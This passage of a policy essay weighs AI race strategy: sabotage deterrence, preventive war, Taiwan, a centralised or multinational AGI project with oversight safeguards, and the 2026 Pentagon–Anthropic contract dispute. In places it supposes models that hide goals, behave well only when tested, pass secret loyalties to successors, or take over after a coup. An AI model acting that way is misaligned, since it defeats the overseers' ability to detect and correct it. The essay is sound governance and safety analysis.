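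Delaney separates this prediction from the question of whether a sabotage standoff would be good. The answer depends on how much a slowdown would improve alignment, how bad it would be to share the future with China, and how likely war is. Suppose that alignment succeeds 60% of the time in an American race and 80% of the time in a joint slowdown, that a shared future is worth 0.8 of an American-led one, and that nuclear war is worth 0. Racing then has an expected value of 0.6 and a peaceful slowdown 0.64, so the standoff is better only if its risk of nuclear war is below about 6%. If a slowdown raised the chance of alignment to 90%, the tolerable risk would be about 17%.

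Delaney suggests that people who prefer the standoff might build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what the project was doing. People who prefer an American race would instead harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Research into verification makes sense for both groups.

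### Would it prevent a war or cause one?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the case made by three RAND researchers that the doctrine would make war more likely. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. Each government would watch the other with something close to paranoia, in what the researchers call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that reached superintelligence before an attack might also block it, so the threat gives both sides a reason to speed up their projects and conceal them.

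Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Frightened governments with poor information would be tempted to attack even without a written doctrine, they argue, and agreed steps and regular talks should make panic less likely. The RAND researchers call the threat "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a rival seeking total power. They are right that abandoning the doctrine would not remove the temptation to attack, but a declared policy of sabotage adds to it, because a government that has promised to act loses credibility if it does nothing.

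Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with large gains in some fields long before others, so there would be no single moment when war looked worthwhile. He wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and infrastructure much harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, partly because it would not interrupt American technical progress.

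Mazarr thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors have misread the Cold War. Peace then rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, which is nearly the opposite of keeping AI projects open to sabotage.

#### When states attack first

In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes too strong to fight. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that push states towards such attacks and apply them to AGI. They consider wars to seize AGI's advantages as well as wars to deny them to a rival. Clark's summary (2025), in *Import AI 430*, is that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them more willing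 to fight over it, but few people would want to withhold that information.

A rough calculation shows how such beliefs could lead to war. Suppose that American domination would do China 10 units of harm, and that the war following a Chinese strike would do it 3 on average. Striking makes sense only if the chance that domination is coming, multiplied by the chance that the strike prevents it, is above 30%. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, Beijing needs to be about 33% sure that domination is coming, and if it has a 50% chance, 60% sure. If the strike has less than a 30% chance of working, it does not make sense even if Beijing is certain that domination is coming.

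The resilience Mazarr describes would therefore make an attack less tempting once it was in place, but building it would be dangerous. If China can see American companies moving their chips underground, its chance of a successful strike falls every month, which gives it a reason to strike early. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to attack a project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

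The historical record is mixed. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, although its experts expected the Soviets to build a bomb eventually. If Fearon's essay in the RAND collection is right that superintelligence would struggle to defeat a nuclear deterrent, China would have much less to fear and less reason to strike.

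### Taiwan

The weakest point in the American AI programme is its dependence on Taiwan's chip factories. A Chinese blockade or invasion of the island could cut off the supply without an attack on American soil.

China has less to lose from an interruption in the chip supply than it used to, because American export controls already keep many of the best chips out of its hands. An interruption would mainly hurt the companies that can still buy them. If the controls widen the American lead from a few months to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, Chinese leaders may conclude that their position will only get worse and that their chance to act is running out. Chip controls are therefore less safe than they seem when one considers only what happens inside the laboratories.

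If a crisis over Taiwan led to war, as Rendall and colleagues fear, AI projects could become targets. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish once the country was fighting China.

Beijing has strong reasons to wait. Chips that American companies have already installed would keep working through a blockade, so the American lead would not disappear at once. A blockade would also wreck much of China's own trade. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. The window argument holds only if China's leaders believe as firmly as Aschenbrenner does that AI will be decisive. More chip factories in the United States would weaken China's motive to attack Taiwan's, but might also give Washington less reason to defend the island.

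### The view into rival laboratories in 2026

Governments can test each other's released models, as American and British officials did with Kimi K3, but a state that wanted to stop a recursion would need to know about unreleased ones.

That leaves espionage, which Delaney expects will let China follow American projects closely, because the companies' security probably won't keep its spies out. He thinks China will have more trouble working out what the discoveries mean, especially as many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. The United States may know less about China's projects than China knows about American ones. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the August CNAS report, says it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to collect technological secrets. Groves's scientists also knew little about their rival, and assumed that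 it was ahead.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the MAIM proposal underestimated how hard it is to observe a rival's project reliably. The events of 2026 mostly support him. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of recursive self-improvement in AI coding agents, and these signs came gradually, through ordinary commercial products, much as Abecassis had predicted. Mazarr sees no sign that either government yet regards its rival's progress as a reason to attack.

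*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly prompted discussion of what China might do to American projects, but some people in Washington have begun to consider what the United States might do to Chinese ones. Stokes wants the government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first, by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or, in an extreme case, military strikes on data centres. He also wants agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such action, and he acknowledges the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in the future.

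In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A year earlier, Wildeford and Delaney had described missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. The taboo is weaker now, but the attack is little evidence of whether one nuclear power would start a war with another over AI, because Iran was already in a conflict and did not hit American territory.

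The break-ins by American AI agents in 2026 add a danger that the 2025 debate barely considered. Wildeford and Delaney worried that if an AI system with no clear operator carried out an attack, nobody would know whom to punish. A Chinese laboratory that found a stray American agent in its systems could not quickly tell whether the agent was there by accident or as the first act of sabotage.

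## One government project instead of several companies

A government superintelligence project would probably be China's most tempting target if it ever decided to sabotage American AI. Supporters of the project accept this risk because they think the state could end the race among American companies, protect their models from theft and pay for safety work that investors neglect. Opponents expect a government project to alarm China, shut out independent critics and give a few officials more power than anyone could check.

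### From contracts to ownership

A government can nationalise AI developers without centralising them (merging them into one project), and the reverse is also possible. It could own five laboratories that still competed, or allow one private company to absorb the rest.

| Form | What the government does | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and security rules | Buys models and sets conditions on security and staff | Companies keep competing |
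| Legal orders | Makes companies do government work first, or decides who gets chips | Ends if one project gets most of the chips |
| Equity stakes | Owns shares and perhaps appoints directors | Continues, but the state profits from the winners |
| Merged project | Combines the leading developers' staff and chips | Ends among the leading American developers |
| Full ownership | Owns the models and data centres | Depends on whether it merges the companies |

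Legal orders can give the government much control over companies without it owning them. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government might use these powers to reserve so many chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but it is disputed whether a president could do it without Congress or the courts. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

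Government equity stakes in AI companies create a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of a company, for example, would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a model.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, spent a year studying how a national project might work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists doubted that officials could run frontier AI research from day to day. The Harrises therefore suggest that the Department of Energy supervise the project while private companies do the research.

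Taxpayers probably couldn't pay for the whole project. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. The Harrises propose giving investors a return from any models the project can safely sell, which would bring back some commercial pressure.

Barnett and Scher suggest that a partnership set up to preserve the American lead might become a full national project if the government decided to seek a decisive strategic advantage.

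### Race pressure at home and abroad

A merged project would have no American competitors, so it would have less reason to skip tests in order to release a model first. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them seem more responsible than their rivals.

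The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a merger might achieve. Suppose that four American companies and one Chinese company are racing, that each knows only its own capability, and that enmity is 0.5, meaning each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. With µ at 2, the formula gives a 44% risk of disaster. If the four American companies merge, only two teams remain and the risk falls to 19%. But a merger under government control might convince both sides that losing would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity would then rise to 1 and the risk to 33%, eliminating more than half of the merger's benefit. The model probably understates the benefit in one respect, because it leaves out any advantage the merged team would get from its extra chips and researchers.

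That advantage is the main reason to expect less racing against China. With a longer lead, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But other effects could shorten the lead. Suppose the lead is four months now. Pooling chips brings American AGI forward by three months, while bureaucracy and security checks delay it by two, so the lead grows to five. If China responds by merging its own laboratories and saves two months, the lead falls to three. Hadshar and Davidson add that a project founded to beat China might be politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

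The Harrises agree that China would notice the project, because nobody could hide its use of electricity, and that China would speed up in response. They doubt this matters much, since they think China is already racing about as hard as it can. Their main evidence is a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they say could be a first move towards a national superintelligence strategy. But China would need the same infrastructure for its stated aim of spreading AI through the economy. If that is all Beijing wants so far, an American state project might persuade it to race.

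### Theft and sabotage

The Harrises think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Mahmood, a witness at a House committee hearing in April 2026, also described an illicit, state-backed campaign to extract American AI technology. If they are right, any lead the United States has over China is insecure.

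Sabotage may be even easier than theft. In November 2024, the Harrises toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers and learned of an attack that would cost less than $30,000 and put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. They redacted the method, so readers cannot judge how realistic it is, but they say protecting against it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that have privileged access to a server's hardware and monitor it even when it is switched off.

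The experts studying whether existing data centres could meet the necessary standard had tentatively concluded that they couldn't. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the Harrises think even new sites such as OpenAI's Stargate are probably vulnerable, and that Edouard Harris warned that dozens might become "stranded assets". American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that over half of government agencies are adopting AI agents, which makes the data centres behind them more attractive targets.

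Merging the companies into a single project would leave fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them with, and better access to the government's security experts. But some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project might have more of them than several smaller ones. It would also be a more valuable target, which would encourage more serious attacks and might bring them sooner, before the defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more to keep models away from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

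A single project is also easier to stop with one attack. Specialists told the Harrises that spreading the project's computing across several states would leave the links between sites too exposed. If an attacker disabled the project's only secure site, it would have to wait or move to a less secure one, where its models would be easier to steal. With several companies, an attack on one would leave the others working.

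Strict security would also make the project harder to staff. The Harrises say that a large share of researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing uses family and financial ties to recruit sources. A project that excluded all of them would lose some of its best researchers, perhaps to Chinese competitors. The project would probably also have to move to a remote site, and some Americans would refuse to go.

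Merging the companies would not by itself fix any of these weaknesses. The government could require high security from several companies and pay for part of it, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest. The evidence of spying and weak defences is therefore a much better argument for strict security rules than for a single project.

### Safety research and outside scrutiny

A central project could fund research that companies have little reason to do. The Harrises argue that investors will pay for abilities that sell but not for methods of controlling systems far beyond today's, so the government would have to. They talked to 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories, whose estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence typically ranged from 10% to 80%.

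A single project could also apply the same limits to all frontier research, which Hastings-Woodhouse sees as a key advantage of government control. At present, a company that pauses because a model looks dangerous may lose business to one that doesn't. She also wants separate teams to pursue different approaches to alignment, because nobody knows which will work. Competing companies try different approaches without anyone planning it, but the director of a single project would have to keep funding ones that looked unpromising.

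The biggest loss would be outside scrutiny. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins by American AI agents in 2026 comes from companies' disclosures and from Britain's AI Security Institute. In a classified project, the same reports would be state secrets. Outside researchers would not have access to the models, and there would be no competitors with the skill and motive to find their faults. Secrecy can also stop people from sharing concerns with colleagues, as when security officers forbade Rotblat to explain why he was leaving Los Alamos.

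Companies aren't fully open either. Dozens of people in companies and government complained to the Harrises that corporate policy teams filter what officials learn. Some researchers wanted to warn the government about risks, but their employers wouldn't let them. A government project could put officials in the same building as the researchers, which would help the state, but not the public, find out about problems.

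Whistleblowers would have uncertain protection. American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Someone who suspects that a model is hiding its goals may be unable to show that the danger is substantial or specific. Hastings-Woodhouse favours instead protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also untested whether whistleblower law covers the internal dissent channels that some agencies run, according to the government's Office of Special Counsel.

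### How a few people could seize power

If AI can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a dictator's orders, a few people who control it could seize power.

The simplest method would be to build AI that openly obeys one person. A president might order the project to train military and administrative systems to follow the president's instructions, with no exception for illegal ones. Supporters could defend this as the normal chain of command.

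A less visible method is to give a model a secret loyalty. Someone with access to training could teach the model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. By the time the government used those successors in its armed forces, the person who planted the loyalty might control them all.

The plotters might not need to tamper with the model. If they alone could use the most capable system, they could ask it to plan a coup, break into communications or work out how to persuade wavering generals. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose sales to competitors. A single project would have no such competitors, so it would lose little by keeping its best systems private.

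Centralisation makes each of these methods easier. Hadshar and Davidson point out that fewer independent experts could detect a secret loyalty, and that no other American project would have AI of similar strength to resist with. Suppose each group able to test a model has a 30% chance of spotting a secret loyalty. If four groups tested it independently, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them spotted it. In practice, rival companies can usually test only the models a competitor releases, so they would help less than in this example.

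Having several companies also means having more executives who might attempt the kind of coup Aschenbrenner feared. One researcher told the Harrises that the head of a leading laboratory was power-hungry and would probably trade American security interests for a better chance of controlling superintelligence. But an executive who attempted a coup would have to defeat the government and the other companies. The Harrises worry that in a national project, a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. That person would already have government authority, and perhaps the cooperation of the armed forces.

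A coup could also lead to loss of control over AI. To do without human helpers, the plotters would have to give AI systems weapons, money and access to important networks, and remove the people who might have stopped them. If the systems had goals of their own, they would then have most of what they needed to take over.

### Weighing the risks

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they stress that they are very uncertain. They would change their minds if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, if regulation couldn't restrain separate companies, or if China failed to respond. Their conclusion also depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%.

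People who think that AI is very likely to escape control should be more willing to accept concentrated power, provided that a central project would be safer. In the earlier expected-value example, a state project that lowered the value of an American win from 1 to 0.9 had to cut a 10% risk of losing control to about 1.9% to break even, a reduction of about four fifths. If the risk starts at 40% and the other figures stay the same, the project only has to cut it to about 34.6%, a reduction of less than a seventh.

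Barnett and Scher think AI is very likely to escape control, but they doubt a national project would be safer than leaving development to today's companies. They expect it to reduce misuse, leave the risk of losing control just as high, and raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high.

They list seven ways the project could fail. China might overtake it, dangerous abilities might spread, a war might break out, or progress might stall for lack of chips or better methods. The project's AI might be misaligned, the project might never gain a decisive advantage, or its leaders might abuse their power. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of avoiding all seven.

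The one advantage they see is that a government that already controlled all frontier development in its country could stop more easily, because it would have fewer developers to coordinate. But its leaders would have to be willing to give up the power they had gathered.

### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI. She asks how to make a central project less dangerous if it happens, and proposes seven safeguards:

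- **Reporting:** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. An emergency channel would reach the president within minutes.
- **Pauses:** Any technical employee could halt a training run. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- **An expert board:** Civilian experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide whether a model was safe enough to continue.
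- **Audit and risk estimates:** Auditors would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- **Intelligence and crisis planning:** Analysts outside the development teams would track China's progress and plan for events such as stolen models, a Chinese breakthrough or an attempted coup.
- **Verification:** A national laboratory would develop ways to check that other countries were keeping an agreement to stop.
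- **Limits on automated research:** The board would decide how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work.

The separation between analysts and developers is sensible, because people who build a weapon have reason to exaggerate how close their rival is. The limit on automated research is also sensible, because if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

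Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, developers could proceed only after presenting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. They would have to present one before training began, after the main training, and before the project used a model for its own research, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. She admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be under heavy pressure to relax the rules.

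The board would be only as independent as its members. One of her models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. A president who could replace board members during a crisis could probably get the vote he wanted.

*America's Superintelligence Project* borrows safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. The Harrises want dangerous training runs to require approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control. They would also forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive model alone. They acknowledge that nuclear procedures are only a partial guide, because an officer can do little with a missile except aim and launch it, while a superintelligence could carry out almost any instruction.

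Another option is to give the project less power to abuse. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could do only the main training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. These measures would preserve some competition, but Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing explanation of what would make the project obey such rules once it had enormous power.

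### A project run by several countries

Putting several governments in charge might prevent any one of them from abusing AGI. The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments began to run communications satellites in the 1960s. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss how this model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment.

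The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are important to the chip supply. So is Taiwan, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would pay one or more companies to do the work. Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would get cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

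The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but so could any four of its partners. The plan's examples of major decisions don't include larger training runs, although these might be the most dangerous step.

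The plan also has physical safeguards in case the US government breaks the rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require the agreement of six founders.

These safeguards would make an American seizure harder, but they have weaknesses. Encryption protects a model in storage, but someone has to decrypt it before it can run, and whoever controls the data centre then may be able to copy it. Nine sets of kill switches would also give spies and saboteurs more targets. And nine governments would probably take longer to decide than one, so the project might lose its lead unless its extra chips and talent made up for the delays.

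To win Washington's agreement, the plan offers it shared costs, foreign researchers and first claim on advanced chips. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, especially the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. The plan's author considers these threats more plausible if governments come to expect an intelligence explosion, but thinks American leaders probably will not expect one. Without that expectation, Washington would have little reason to give its allies a veto. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes the plan, consists mostly of unfinished work that its researchers do not intend to continue.

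Others have proposed an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of one secure, closely monitored international project that would continue AI development while the rest of the world stopped. Forethought's plan, by contrast, would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, in order to leave competitors behind. A UN project would have more legitimacy than one run by the United States or a small coalition, but China or Russia could veto it in the Security Council.

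### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Suppose a model is helping to build its successor. An engineer notices that it behaves well whenever it detects a test. In unmonitored work, it plants instructions that would give the successor the same hidden goals. What happens next depends on whether she works for a single government project or for one of several companies.

| Who | Company with outside evaluators | Classified project | Classified project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards |
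|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Can warn managers, evaluators or the press | Can warn superiors, an inspector general or Congress through secure channels | Can halt the training run at once |
| Outside experts | Can confirm the danger and perhaps publish it | Have no access | Sit on the board and can forbid further training |
| Chief executive or project director | Can stop the model | Can stop the model | Can extend the halt, but needs the board's approval to resume |
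| President | Can try to use legal orders | Can stop the whole project | Can stop the whole project, but not lawfully restart it alone |
| Other American developers | Keep going | None at the frontier | None at the frontier |

In the company, the engineer's main difficulty is getting anyone to act. The evaluators might confirm her finding within days if the company gave them the right access, but they couldn't switch the model off. Their warning might alarm customers and politicians enough to force a halt. But if a competitor were only a month behind, the chief executive might decide to patch the visible behaviour and continue. Even if the company stopped completely, other companies would still be training similar models, perhaps with the same flaw.

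In a single classified project, one order from the director could stop all frontier development in the country. But if the director ignored a researcher who warned of danger, she would have few other places to go. Telling a journalist could mean prison, and a member of Congress who was cleared to hear her might not understand the evidence. A president who believed that China was about to win might decide that the risk was worth taking, without the public knowing about the decision.

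Under Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards, the engineer would call a duty officer, who would stop the run without questioning her decision. The officer would have had no contact with the model, so it could not have manipulated them. The engineer would explain her reasons to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and if the teams found her case credible, the board would hear it a few hours later. This is by far the best of the three procedures for a model still in training. It would be weaker if the model had already copied itself elsewhere, or if the president had filled the board with people who wanted to continue.

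Under Forethought's multinational plan, the leaders of nine countries would have access to a kill switch. If an engineer's own government ignored her warnings, she might still hope that Canada or Japan would act, provided the project's secrecy rules let her tell them.

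## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the American government came closer than ever to commandeering a leading AI developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on the military's use of its model Claude, and threatened to force the company to comply or to blacklist it. The dispute shows how officials who might one day run a state AGI project treated a developer's safeguards.

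### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

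Both limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that the law on surveillance was out of date. American agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI could combine millions of these records into a profile of almost anyone. The Pentagon could therefore have obeyed the law and still done much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

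Hegseth hardened the Pentagon's position in January, when he ordered it to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

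Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The Pentagon had a practical reason for making both. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Claude was then the only model the military used for its most sensitive work, and a defence official admitted that "we need them and we need them now". Michael told CBS News that no company would remove software the department was using until the department had an alternative.

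Cancelling the $200 million contract would have been a weak threat. Anthropic was worth $380 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), and could easily afford the loss. The label was much more dangerous because it could frighten away other customers.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

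### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. It mainly lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The government used it during the Covid pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators. The act also lets the government collect information from industry, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so the president can't use the act to take over a factory.

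No court has decided whether the act can force a company to change an AI model. The answer may depend on what exactly the government orders:

- **The same model on different terms.** Anthropic's two limits were clauses in a contract, so the Pentagon could order the existing model without them. But the government's own rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. The courts would have to decide whether a ban on certain uses counts as one of those terms, in the way that a price or a delivery date does.
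- **A different model.** Claude might still refuse some tasks because of its training. To remove those refusals, Anthropic would have to train a new version, and the same rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A defence consultant made a related point to Axios, that the act speeds up the production of commercial goods, whereas Claude's government version is custom-built software.

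The government would have some good legal arguments. Factories have often had to adapt their products to military specifications, and judges are reluctant to overrule a president during a war. Congress has also authorised compulsory contracts, whereas it never authorised Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Still, an order to retrain a model against its developer's judgement would go well beyond the Defense Production Act's usual purpose of getting more of an existing product sooner. Hegseth never issued such an order, so whether it would be legal remains unsettled.

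### The blacklisting and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

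Hegseth's order, taken literally, might have crippled Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, both work with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that hours after the announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. Duffy added that the US government had never put the label on a Chinese AI company. Michael also kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

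OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the deadline. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it also rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. According to TechInformed, the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on rules that the government writes. On 2 March, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. That addressed one of Amodei's main worries, although the word "intentionally" is open to interpretation.

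OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, and it can update the classifiers, or automatic filters, that check whether the military is respecting the contract. On paper, this gives OpenAI a way to detect violations, which Anthropic lacked, though Amodei dismissed the arrangement to his staff as "safety theater". The Pentagon's stated fear of interference by Anthropic seems odd, because the Pentagon accepted a supplier with a greater ability to interfere.

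If the government breaks the agreement, OpenAI's remedy is to end it. Duffy points out that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
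| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Next step | Government appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic's petition to the full court |

In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to a ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August, she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She struck down the designation under Section 3252, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

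Michael wrote the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memo in which he warned that a "hostile party" might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this. Once the military has installed a model, the company has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests every new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

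The D.C. Circuit considered the broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic may be unable to change an installed model, but it shapes the next one through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever. It held that this influence was enough to count as manipulation. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", wrote Judge Gregory Katsas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also mentioned the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

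Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation next to sabotage and malicious functions, so she read that word as covering deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of the law. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them. The government's fear is reasonable in principle, since a developer could plant a secret loyalty that the Pentagon's tests miss. That risk is a reason to better test every supplier's models, but it does not explain why the government singled out the company that had stated its limits openly.

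#### The position in December 2026

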